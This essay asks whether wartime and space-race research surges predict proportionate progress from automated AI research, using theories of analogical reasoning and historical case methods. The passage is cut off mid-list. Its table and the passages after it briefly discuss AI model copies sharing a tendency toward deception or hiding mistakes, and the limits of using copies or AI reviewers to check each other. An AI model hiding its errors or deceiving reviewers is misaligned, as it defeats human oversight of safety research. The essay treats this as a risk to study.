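# Judging whether past surges in research labour are a guide to automated AI research

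## Arguing from past research surges to AI research labour

A research surge is a rapid, deliberate expansion of the workforce on one technical goal. The two best-known examples are the American programmes that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War (the Manhattan Project) and landed people on the Moon in 1969 (Apollo). Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite both when they discuss the prospect that AI developers will run far more AI models as researchers than any laboratory now has staff. Some take these programmes as evidence that a huge increase in research labour brings success, while others doubt that the precedent applies to AI. They disagree partly about AI and partly about the logical question of when an event in one case gives a reason to expect something similar in another.

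### The programmes and the prospect

The Manhattan Project grew out of a 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany was probably pursuing the research. Roosevelt approved American work on uranium that October. The US Army later took charge, built factories to produce uranium and plutonium, and ran a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to design the weapons. The first test came in July 1945 and the bombing of Hiroshima three weeks later. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, uses a once-secret personnel report to trace the project's growth from discussions and plans on paper in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 active employees 22 months later. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official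 history, gives about 130,000, so the usual figure of 125,000 is sound. But that figure counts only the people employed at the peak. Workers left constantly and employers replaced them, and Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended.

Apollo began in May 1961, when President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing by the end of the decade. NASA (2023), in its historical data book, records total employment at the space agency and its contractors of 46,700 in 1960 and 411,000 in 1965, the peak year. Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* gives slightly higher numbers, which add up to 433,000. The familiar figure of 400,000 is about right, but it covers everyone who worked for NASA, including the people who built weather satellites and planetary probes. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* credits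 Apollo with a tenfold rise in contractor staff, from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, but the second number is the data book's total for all NASA contractors, and the first dates from the year before Kennedy's decision. Apollo's own share must have been smaller, because human spaceflight took about half of NASA's budget, most of it for Apollo.

Automated AI research means that AI systems do the work by which people now improve AI: they read the literature, propose ideas, write and run experiments, and interpret the results. Some of this is already happening. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the developer Anthropic that in March 2026 AI systems did 1% of its research and development while people supervised them only at a high level, and that by August the share had reached 26%. The article also estimates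 that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. This estimate counts human-equivalent researchers, each being the amount of AI output that matches one person's research over the same period. That count may differ from the number of AI research instances, which are running copies of a model doing research work.

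In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. One premise of their letter was that the companies are close to fully automating AI research.

Developers could direct part of this labour to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. But someone has to judge the results, which can be difficult. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which people can evaluate much like ordinary experimental science, from conceptual research, which they must evaluate mostly by thinking the argument through. Early trials have been empirical. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems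 devise training methods against ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures.

### What people use the comparison for

In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation called for a government effort modelled on the wartime project, because forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work a person can) would arrive had moved sharply closer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes a 2024 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urging a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI rather than make it safe. Both proposals assume that a concentrated effort can achieve its goal. Leopold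 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the history more narrowly in Situational Awareness' *The Project*. He recounts that a few physicists warned about a bomb and colleagues dismissed them, until experimental results changed minds and the government acted. He expects opinion on AGI to move the same way. This is a prediction about how a project would start, and it has no bearing on how much each additional researcher would achieve afterwards.

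Comparisons with existing research labour can also suggest that adding more would not speed up AI dramatically. In Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner passes on an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who asks why the tens of thousands of academic machine-learning researchers don't contribute more to progress at the leading labs if more research effort would make such a difference.

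Writers sometimes cite past surges only to convey size. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined. They also point out that a fully automated research workforce could grow a hundredfold in months or years, an expansion that took the US researcher population seven decades. Neither comparison is an argument that the spending or the growth will succeed, but readers can still take it as one, partly because they know that Apollo succeeded.

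The hopeful argument, called the test claim here, is that crash programmes multiplied their workforces within a few years and met their goals, so AI developers will turn millions of AI research instances into proportionate progress. The claim covers both research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safe, and it is stronger than what prominent advocates assert. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects perhaps 100 million automated researchers, but he denies that a million times more researchers would make research a million times faster. He estimates a tenfold speed-up, with a decade of progress on algorithms made within a year. The assumption that progress will be proportionate is the weakest part of the test claim, but people can easily make it when they see only a headcount of AI instances.

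### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the standard form of an argument from analogy. A source case and a target case are alike in certain known respects, and the source case has some further feature, so the target case has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think other planets harbour life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons. In the test claim, the source cases are the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and the target case is an AI developer with millions of instances. The shared feature is a workforce that multiplies within a few years, and the inferred feature is correspondingly fast progress.

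Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, laid such arguments out in 1966 as a table with one column for each case. Three terms that John Maynard Keynes introduced in 1921 describe its contents. The positive analogy consists of the known likenesses and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. The feature one wants to infer starts out in the neutral analogy. A partial table for the test claim looks like this:

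| | Past surges (source) | Automated AI research (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | The workforce multiplied within a few years | Research labour would multiply within a few years |
| Positive analogy | Spending reached national scale | Spending has reached national scale |
| Negative analogy | Managers had to recruit, house and replace workers | A developer copies a trained model |
| Negative analogy | Plant and equipment grew along with the staff | Labour can grow much faster than computing hardware |
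| Neutral analogy | The programme met its goal | Progress in proportion to labour? |

Hesse also distinguished between horizontal and vertical relations in such a table. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between cases, such as the resemblance between NASA's growth and the growth of an AI workforce. Vertical relations hold within a single case, and causal ones mattered most to her. For example, NASA's growth helped to bring about the Moon landing. An argument may include many similarities between cases without including any vertical relations.

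*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) reviews experiments on how people recall past cases, which usually find that people recall cases that look similar on the surface. In one study, participants had to argue a point about a scenario that paralleled a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of them used the film when the scenario resembled it in surface details, compared with 30% when only the underlying structure matched. Experts are better at recalling structurally similar cases within their own field. The Manhattan Project has famous scientists, a dangerous technology and a race between states, so it would probably come to mind in discussions of AI whether or not its staffing is relevant.

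A list of twenty similarities between Apollo and an AI lab would be worth little until someone had worked out which of them affect the outcome. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion, and textbooks still advise that more similarities make a stronger analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to distrust this. "Has the same colour as" among swans behaves formally just like "is congruent with" among line segments, yet the fact that swans of one colour flock together is no reason to expect congruent lines in clusters. In another example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is colder than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, and so more like Antarctica, but cold works against life, so the argument is weaker for present-day Mars despite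 the closer resemblance.

### Hesse's and Bartha's conditions

Hesse's remedy was to set three requirements. First, the cases must share observable similarities. Second, the vertical relations in the source must be causal in some acceptable scientific sense, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of causation could hold in the target. Third, no essential property or causal relation of the source may turn out to belong to the negative analogy. She illustrated the third requirement with the theory of heat conduction, which scientists developed by analogy with fluid flow. In her view, the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

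Critics find the requirements too strict. Mathematicians reason fruitfully by analogy where there is nothing to observe and no causation. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and guessed, without a causal theory, that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. The word "essential" is also a problem, because which properties are essential depends on what one is trying to infer.

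English law shows this dependence. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a dead snail. The consumer had had no chance to inspect the contents. Courts later extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. They declined to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he could have examined the crane and in fact knew of its defects. A lift is no more like a bottle of ginger beer than a crane is, but the cases were decided differently because liability depended on the opportunity to inspect. A material difference is one that, like this, would change the outcome being inferred. (This is the legal sense of "material"; Hesse used "material analogy" to mean observable likeness.) Secrecy is probably not a material difference for the test claim, since the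 Manhattan Project was secret and Apollo largely public, and both succeeded.

The philosopher Paul Bartha built his 2010 account around this dependence on the conclusion. He starts from the vertical relations and sets two conditions:

- **Prior association.** The source case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the further feature that one wants to infer.
- **Potential for generalisation.** There must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case, and in particular no known difference that would break it.

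For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one may conjecture that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Bartha would judge this analogy by examining the proof for rectangles, not by asking how similar rectangles and boxes are. He would write out the proof, note which concepts and assumptions it uses, and check whether any of them is known to lack a counterpart in three dimensions.

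An analogy that meets both conditions may show only that an idea deserves investigation, or it may raise the probability of a conclusion by some definite amount. Franklin needed only the weaker kind of support before he called for the experiment, and something close to it can be enough to support a call for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. The test claim needs the stronger kind because it is a forecast.

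### Which connection does the test claim rely on?

The records of NASA and the Manhattan Project don't isolate the effect of adding people, the simplest explanation for why the work went faster, because labour, money and plant all grew together and each programme ran only once. Between 1960 and 1965, NASA's total workforce grew about ninefold and its annual budget about tenfold, and American Spacecraft lists major new installations in Texas, Florida and Mississippi. Most Manhattan Project employees built or ran factories, and by Wellerstein's reading of the records, Los Alamos employed a couple of thousand people at most.

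The timing of the peaks suggests that hiring followed the engineering plan. Manhattan Project employment peaked in June 1944, more than a year before the first test. NASA's peaked in 1965, and by the year of the landing the agency and its contractors had shed some 190,000 people. Managers racing a deadline would hardly have let so many go if headcount simply drove speed. More likely, the plan determined how many people each phase required. If so, the projects succeeded because they had a workable plan and enough people and money to carry it out.

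The wartime bomb efforts of other countries fit that reading. Gosling credits Britain with significant theoretical contributions but notes that it could not spare the resources for a full programme while it fought for survival. German scientists continued their fission research, but their government never developed a coherent strategy. In Japan, shortages kept the work from getting priority. Both resources and organisation therefore mattered. This gives some support to the prior association, because a much smaller American effort would probably have produced no bomb by 1945. However, these cases are evidence about the minimum effort needed, and they don't show what a workforce ten times larger would have achieved.

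The two outcomes also differ, because a crash programme either meets its goal by the deadline or fails to, whereas "proportionate progress" describes a rate. To support a claim about rates, the source cases would have to show that a programme with nine times the people moved about nine times as fast, and meeting a goal by a deadline does not show this. On Bartha's first condition, the source cases therefore support only a weaker version of the test claim, that a large, organised and well-supplied workforce can reach some goals that a small one cannot reach in time.

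Bartha's second condition requires checking what could break even this diluted connection in the target. Chan and colleagues list four frictions: diminishing returns to research, limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. They consider the evidence mixed on how much these would slow progress. Limited computing power is the clearest candidate for a material difference. The Manhattan Project's factory sites, Oak Ridge and Hanford, were built as the staff arrived, whereas millions of AI instances might share roughly the same hardware for their experiments as a few thousand people do now. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner accepts that this is the most important bottleneck but argues that automated researchers would waste much less of the hardware, because they could check code exhaustively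 before a run, predict many results without running anything, and learn more from small experiments. Colleagues at AI labs agreed with him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. If he is right, the added labour could still produce a large gain, though not one nearly proportionate to its size.

Other important differences favour AI labour. Construction at Hanford lost an average of 20% of its workers every month, whereas a developer that has trained one capable AI researcher can copy it and does not lose the copies to turnover. Bradbury's objection also needs scrutiny, because academics may add little to the labs' progress as a result of working outside them, with less computing power and different aims. If so, their record is weak evidence about AI instances working inside the labs.

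For safety research, the decisive difference may be how clearly success can be judged. NASA's charter left little room for dispute about whether a mission had succeeded, and the bomb test in New Mexico was just as unambiguous, so each programme could correct its course against a clear standard. Benchmark work of the kind that Chen and colleagues automated has such a standard, at least for the failures the benchmarks capture. Conceptual alignment research mostly lacks one, so extra labour there could produce a lot of work that nobody can sort into good and bad.

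These conclusions come from applying two conditions once, to two famous successes. Several other methods can make the test stricter. A systematic list of similarities and differences, with the expected effect of each on the outcome, makes it harder to overlook a material difference or count an irrelevant one. Comparing several surges by fixed rules, including failures, can help separate the effect of labour from that of the money and planning that came with it. A reference class adds a base rate, the share of comparable efforts that met their goals. Converting past and AI labour to one unit shows whether 400,000 NASA workers and a million AI instances are amounts of the same thing. Extrapolation tests examine how far the relationship between labour and progress can be extended beyond the scales at which it has been observed. Evidence from AI research itself can test that relationship directly.

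## Listing likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught a Harvard course on the uses of history to legislators, ambassadors and military officers. Their students knew surprisingly little history but constantly cited it to support decisions they already thought right. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Neustadt and May set out a routine for checking such arguments. The steps are short because, according to a New York Review of Books review that year, an official in a crisis will spend no more time on them than on the television news.

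### The swine flu decision of 1976

In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, came down with influenza. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. He and several others had a swine flu virus related to the one that experts blamed for the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the whole population, but the pandemic never came. The next health secretary asked Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to find out how the government had reached its decision. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the decision from files and interviews, and Neustadt and May later made it one of their main examples.

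The Field Grade Leader's *Thinking in Time*, a summary for military planners, says their routine starts by sorting beliefs about the present situation into the known, the unclear and the presumed. A vaccine committee held the decisive meeting on swine flu at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) on 10 March. By then officials knew that 13 soldiers had fallen ill with the virus and that as many as 500 had probably caught it. They also knew that searches elsewhere in New Jersey, at other Army camps and abroad had found no human outbreak. It was unclear whether the virus would return the next winter and how severe it would be. Leading experts presumed that a pandemic follows whenever the proteins on the surface of the flu virus change sharply, and that such changes happen about once a decade. They had good records of only three pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968.

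The same sorting helps with the test claim. The known facts are that AI systems already do a growing part of developers' research and that a developer can copy a trained model. It is unclear how much faster research goes when a developer adds copies but no hardware. The claim presumes that larger workforces caused the earlier programmes to succeed, and that an AI instance adds to progress much as a recruit did.

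Next, one lists the likenesses and differences between the present and each past case that comes to mind. May's rule of thumb, according to Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, was that anyone who could not name at least three of each needed to discuss the case further. A list for 1976 and 1918 could have looked like this:

- **Likenesses.** The viruses were related, the new one passed from person to person, and people under 50 had no antibodies against it.
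- **Differences.** Doctors now had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that killed many of the victims in 1918. Swine flu had been mild when it last circulated among people, in the 1920s. At Fort Dix it had given way to another strain.

The committee knew all this, and none of its members expected an exact repeat of 1918. But nobody could rule one out, and officials higher up in the government stated the comparison with more certainty. The CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and noted the link to the 1918 virus. Within two days of receiving his memorandum, the health secretary told the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans that year.

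A list can also show how much of a conclusion the past case supports. In 1950 President Truman sent troops to South Korea because the North's invasion reminded him of the unopposed aggressions of the 1930s. Neustadt and May thought he was right to do so. But the failure in the 1930s was not repelling invaders, so the precedent supported only restoring the border. Truman went further and tried to take North Korea, and China entered the war. The test claim also goes further than its precedent supports, because meeting goals does not establish proportionate progress.

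The next step in the routine is to trace the history of the issue. Neustadt and May borrowed this step from Avram Goldberg, head of the grocery chain Stop & Shop, who asked his managers to tell him the story instead of the problem. Neustadt and May recommended drawing a timeline that starts at the earliest date that matters. In 1979 a senator demanded the withdrawal of a Soviet brigade that American intelligence had noticed in Cuba, and the dispute helped to block an arms treaty. Nobody in the Carter administration had asked when the brigade arrived. It had almost certainly been there since 1962. It is easy to make a similar mistake with crash programmes by starting the timeline when hiring starts. A timeline of the Manhattan Project that began in 1942 would leave out the discovery of fission in 1938, without which managers would not have known whom to hire or what to build.

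The last step takes its name from Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the 10 March meeting. He asked what evidence would make the committee stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, and nobody answered. Gina Kolata, in *Flu*, gives examples of what might have counted, such as finding that every case was mild or that only the Fort Dix soldiers had caught the virus. Everything the searches had found by then was consistent with the second. Sencer's staff had already dismissed storage because a vaccine takes two weeks to work and air travellers could spread flu faster than that.

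Neustadt and May also wanted experts to state odds, since two people who give different numbers have to explain why. Most of the committee privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not tell each other. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that some members may have used the same figure for both the chance of spread and the chance of severe disease. Giving 2% to each implies a 1 in 2,500 chance of another 1918, and giving 20% to each implies 1 in 25. The members could have differed by a factor of 100 without noticing, because all of them could agree that a pandemic was possible.

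Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people. In December the government suspended it after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, among the vaccinated. The absence of a pandemic does not prove the decision wrong, since even a modest risk might have justified buying the vaccine. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their report, Neustadt and Fineberg argue more narrowly that only the manufacturing decision was urgent, because producers had to order eggs in which to grow the virus. They criticise Sencer for tying mass vaccination to the same deadline, when he could have made it wait for a trigger such as a second outbreak of a given size.

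People who disagree about the test claim could also set triggers for changing their minds. A believer might agree to drop the claim if a developer ran ten times as many AI instances on the same hardware and its research went less than twice as fast. A sceptic might agree to accept the claim, at least for increases of up to tenfold, if the research went eight times as fast.

### How policymakers choose their precedents

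The routine deals with the cases that come to mind, so its results depend heavily on which ones do. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used declassified records and interviews to study how the Johnson administration decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. He found that policymakers used analogies to define the situation, judge the stakes, find a response, and assess each option's chances of success, morality and dangers.

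The Korean War influenced officials most. It led them to see Vietnam as an invasion of one state by another, and to think that American troops could save the South. It also made them fear that too much force might bring in China, as it had in 1950. Khong uses the Korean analogy to explain why Johnson escalated step by step when some advisers wanted heavier bombing from the start. A general belief in resisting communism would have justified either course.

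Khong concluded that policymakers tended to take the first precedent that came to mind, often because of a surface resemblance, and to keep it despite contrary evidence. Korea and Vietnam, for example, were both divided Asian countries with a communist North. In October 1964 George Ball, the undersecretary of state, listed differences between them in a memorandum, but it did not change US policy. He noted that South Korea had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion by a large army, while South Vietnam's governments kept falling and its enemy infiltrated slowly.

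Analogies might not shape decisions at all, because politicians may choose them afterwards to sell a policy. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, argues that this use has grown since the attacks of September 2001. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) cites a study in which public appeals to a historical analogy moved opinion on foreign policy by about 7%. Khong's best reply to the doubt about decisions is that officials relied on Korea in private discussions, where they had less reason to perform, and that the analogy accounts for details of the policy they chose. People probably use analogies for AI in both ways. A call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" defines the situation as a race, raises the stakes and proposes a response. The test claim uses the precedent only to predict success, and a comparison that is good enough for one of these tasks may fail at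 another. Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, which collects 55 analogies for AI, similarly argues that an analogy is more or less suitable for a purpose, rather than right or wrong.

The psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak tested the role of surface resemblance by asking participants how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the flesh around it. The answer is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people normally find this solution. About 30% found it after reading a story in which soldiers converge on a fort from several sides, and about 75% did when the experimenters hinted that the story might help. Many participants had therefore remembered the story without thinking to use it.

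Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, tested remembering a case separately from judging it. Their participants read a large set of stories and later read new ones that resembled them in different ways. The new stories mostly reminded people of old ones with similar characters and objects. But when participants rated how well conclusions from one story would carry over to another, they gave high ratings to pairs with the same causal structure. This is encouraging for Neustadt and May, since it suggests that people who recall the Manhattan Project for poor reasons can still judge the comparison well once they have both cases in front of them.

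The evidence on recall is mixed. In the experiments in *How analogies are generated*, people came up with their own analogies for a problem, and most of these shared a deep structure with it but had little surface resemblance. Critics replied that the participants might have been inventing parallels instead of remembering them. The film study described earlier was meant to settle this, and Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes it as support for the older finding. One remedy is to state the structure in general terms before searching for cases. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) report in *Reviving inert knowledge* that this helps people retrieve past events by their structure. For the test claim, one would look for "research efforts whose labour grew much faster than their equipment", which does not bring to mind the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

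### Five differences from the Manhattan Project

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* provides a real list of differences to examine. Martin and Halina wrote it in 2019, when several public figures were calling for a crash programme to develop AI. They argued against the idea that lavish funding would produce advanced AI, because the bomb project had succeeded through an unusual set of circumstances that AI lacked. The test claim is about research labour rather than funding, so some of their differences matter less to it, and others have changed in the seven years since.

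**The science came first.** By 1942 the bomb's designers could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, though Martin and Halina slightly overstate the case when they say that the designers needed to do very little more. In 1944, measurements at Los Alamos showed that plutonium made in reactors would set itself off too early in the simple gun-type bomb planned for it, and the laboratory had to reorganise around a different design. The contrast with AI still holds, because as of late 2026 researchers have no agreed theory of intelligence, natural or artificial. Martin and Halina thought that heavy investment would be much riskier without settled principles, but this has not proved true at least for research on capabilities, where developers have kept improving their models largely by trial and measurement. The lack of a theory matters more for safety research, because it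 is hard to guarantee how a system will behave in new situations without understanding why it behaves as it does.

**The problem was tightly constrained.** Once physicists knew that enough fissile material in a small enough space would explode, the remaining questions were how to make the material and how to bring it together. Everyone at the first test could see that it had worked. Martin and Halina contrast this with general AI, for which researchers had neither well-defined problems nor an agreed test of success. The final goal still lacks both, but much day-to-day research has clear targets, such as making a model cheaper to train or raising its score on a benchmark. This difference has therefore weakened for capability research and for safety work that benchmarks can measure, but it remains for conceptual alignment research.

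**The experts were in one place.** Scientists fleeing Central Europe in the 1930s joined a young generation of American physicists, and the war put most of the relevant talent to work on one goal. AI researchers were, and still are, spread among competing companies with different incentives. But the test claim concerns the labour inside one developer, which can assign many copies of its best model to the same goal, so AI labour can be more concentrated than the physicists were.

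**The bomb project had far more money.** The bomb cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 dollars, and Martin and Halina doubted that any technical project could attract such sums without a wealthy state behind it, probably at war. They noted that no national AI strategy came close. By Chan and colleagues' estimate, AI companies now outspend both past programmes combined relative to US GDP, in peacetime and largely with private money. Part of the original contrast remains, because the spending is divided among rivals and much of it pays for serving customers, so the total overstates how much goes to research on any one goal.

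**Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project.** In 2019, Martin and Halina judged that concerns about AI were not on that scale. The difference is smaller now. Companies and governments hurry because they fear that rivals will get there first, but concern about AI has also led some of the companies' own employees to ask for the means to slow down, in the July 2026 letter mentioned earlier. The Manhattan Project's scientists had no comparable movement for delay while they believed that Germany might win. Fear on that scale is probably unnecessary anyway, since Cold War rivalry was enough for Apollo to meet its goal.

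Martin and Halina add one likeness. The Manhattan Project was a clear success only if the goal was a working bomb. A group of its physicists warned in the Franck Report that using the weapon would lead to an arms race, but they had little influence on what happened. This matters for the words "met their goals" in the test claim, because success for AI developers includes keeping control of what they build, and the Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for that.

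### A table for the test claim

The items in Martin and Halina's list go out of date at different rates because each describes AI at one moment. The table below has a date on both columns to make it easier to see which entries need updating. The test claim predicts progress in proportion to labour, and the table also shows how each difference would change that outcome. The 2026 entries cover both capabilities and safety research.

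| Feature | Past surges (1942–45 and 1961–69) | Automated AI research (December 2026) | Effect on progress per unit of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the goal | A bomb that explodes; a crew that lands on the Moon and returns | Clear targets for many tasks, but no agreed test for general intelligence or for alignment | Lowers it, mostly for safety |
| Maturity of the science | Basic principles known before the hiring began | Methods that work, without a theory that explains them | Uncertain: more dead ends, but perhaps more easy discoveries |
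| Ease of checking results | Tests and flights gave plain answers, at great cost | Quick for code and benchmarks, slow and disputed for conceptual work | Raises it where checks are automatic, lowers it elsewhere |
| Training of newcomers | Managers had to recruit and train each person | Each new copy has the full skills of the original | Raises it |
| Learning on the job | People improved with practice, but took their skills with them when they left | Instances can pass on notes; the model itself improves when the developer retrains it | Uncertain: depends on how often and how well developers retrain |
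| Trust in workers | Officials vetted people individually and restricted what they knew | Copies share the same flaws, which may include deception | Lowers it, mostly for safety |
| Review capacity | Supervisors joined along with the staff | A few thousand people, helped by AI reviewers of uncertain reliability | Lowers it unless AI reviewers are reliable |
| Size | Peaks of about 125,000 and 411,000 people | Potentially millions of human-equivalent researchers at one developer | Unknown, because no past case is as large |

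The rows on training and learning describe different things. A developer saves months of instruction by copying a model, but a human recruit who spends a year on a project usually ends it much better at the work. An instance can write down a useful trick for other instances, but this helps only if they find the note and apply it properly. If the developer trains the next model on what thousands of instances have learned, every copy improves at once, which no human workforce can do.

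Trust also works differently for copies. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, but his disloyalty did not make his colleagues disloyal. If a model tends to hide its mistakes, all of its copies probably do too, so using one copy to check another may not reveal the problem. The risk is greatest in safety research, because the copies would help decide whether systems like themselves are safe.

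A rough calculation shows why review could matter so much. Suppose a developer employs 5,000 researchers and runs AI labour equal to a million more. Each person would have to keep up with the work of 200 researchers, which at ten minutes per researcher per day would take more than 33 hours a day. People could check samples, and automatic tests could screen out much of the bad work, so the developer could still use some of the work that nobody read. But where a result needs human judgement, running more AI instances would mainly add to the work waiting for review. In the past programmes, by contrast, new staff included people who could supervise others, so the capacity to review grew with the work.

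The rows count against proportionate progress more strongly for safety than for capabilities. Capability research has many targets that a computer can score, and it benefits fully from the ease of copying. Some safety research shares these advantages, including the benchmark experiments by Chen and colleagues. The rest faces unclear goals, disputed results and limited trust all at once. Even for capabilities, the table doesn't support any particular rate of progress. It gives reasons to expect an AI workforce to grow more easily than NASA's did, but that is far from enough to establish the test claim.

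### Weighing the rows and choosing them

The most obvious weakness of such a table is that its rows have no weights. A reader who counts the rows marked "raises" and "lowers" would be treating all eight features as equally important, though one of them might matter more than the other seven combined.

One answer is not to add the rows up at all. Under Bartha's conditions, discussed earlier, a single difference that breaks the causal connection defeats the analogy. If progress depends on review and review cannot expand, the ease of training newcomers does not make up for that. Filling in the final column at least requires people to say which connections they think matter. The Strategist argues that anyone who uses a historical analogy is already committed to claims about which factors were causes, and that these claims are much harder to defend openly than the bare statement that two situations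 are alike. Stating odds would help too. Two people who both write "lowers it" beside review capacity may discover that one expects to lose a tenth of the potential progress and the other nine tenths. But these would still be guesses, and the table cannot show whose is better.

The author also chooses the rows, and a motivated author can pick ones that support a preferred conclusion. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, sent him a memo comparing France's position in Vietnam in 1954 with America's in 1965. Bundy found almost no likenesses and many differences. France had fought to keep a colony, while the United States was supporting an independent nation; the French war was unpopular at home, while Johnson had just won a landslide. Each entry was defensible, but Bundy had picked the year in which France was close to defeat. In 1950 or 1951, before its heaviest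 commitment, France would have looked much more like the United States of 1965. He could also have asked whether the United States might come to resemble the France of 1954, as it did by 1968.

None of the eight rows in the table above mentions computing power, the clearest candidate for a material difference under Bartha's conditions. Someone who relied on the table alone would miss this, because its layout doesn't show that anything has been left out.

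Neustadt and May would reply that a written list is easier to correct than an impression. A critic can add a missing row, or redo Bundy's comparison for 1951 and see what changes. It helps to state the proposed conclusion before listing anything, to compare more than one past case, and to let someone who rejects the conclusion write half of the rows. But Johnson had access to both Ball's list and Bundy's, and these precautions work only if the person making the decision wants criticism.

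There is little evidence on how much the routine improves decisions. Donato's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which President Kennedy and his advisers used few analogies and questioned the ones they used. They did this more than twenty years before *Thinking in Time* appeared, and Donato accepts that crediting the peaceful outcome to good use of history would be simplistic. Neustadt and May also drew their lessons from episodes whose endings they already knew. Their method is good at exposing assumptions, such as the belief that a larger workforce caused an earlier success. But estimating how much a feature matters requires cases in which it varied, including some that failed.

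## Comparing several past cases by fixed rules

One past case is weak evidence for a forecast even when the comparison is good. Luck may have decided its outcome, and the case alone cannot show which of its features mattered. Someone who looks for a single case is also likely to choose a convenient one. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied only on the record of Milford Haven in Britain. Milford Haven had not operated long enough to prove it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspect that people often search for analogies only until they find one that supports their forecast.

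People tend to rely on one or two past cases even when others are easy to find. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, the head of a major film studio says he typically used one earlier film to forecast a new film's revenue, and had never used more than two.

### George's structured, focused comparison

While working at the RAND Corporation, the political scientist Alexander George came to think that academic research gave American officials too little help with Cold War crises. In his prize lecture *Knowledge for Statecraft* (1999), he credits Neustadt and May with warning officials against relying on one analogy, but criticises them for not explaining how to draw lessons from many cases of the same kind.

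George's method, structured, focused comparison, starts with a class of events, such as attempts to deter an attack. The comparison is structured because the researcher writes a set of general questions and answers all of them for every case. It is focused because the researcher studies only the parts of each case that are relevant to the research aim. The Cuban missile crisis, for instance, could be studied as a case of deterrence, negotiation or crisis management, and each would need different questions. George and Bennett, in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*, explain that earlier case studies had not produced general knowledge because each author followed personal interests and used whatever records were available. They also advise against choosing cases merely because they are interesting or well documented, which is probably why most people choose the Manhattan Project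 and Apollo.

The method produces what George calls conditional generalisations about the circumstances in which a strategy tends to work and those in which it does not. He thought officials would find these more useful than broad statements of probability. If deterrence had worked in six of ten past crises, for example, an official would still need to know whether the present crisis was more like those six or the four in which it failed.

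For the test claim, a researcher could ask the same five questions about every research surge:

- How much did the workforce grow, and how quickly?
- Did equipment grow along with it?
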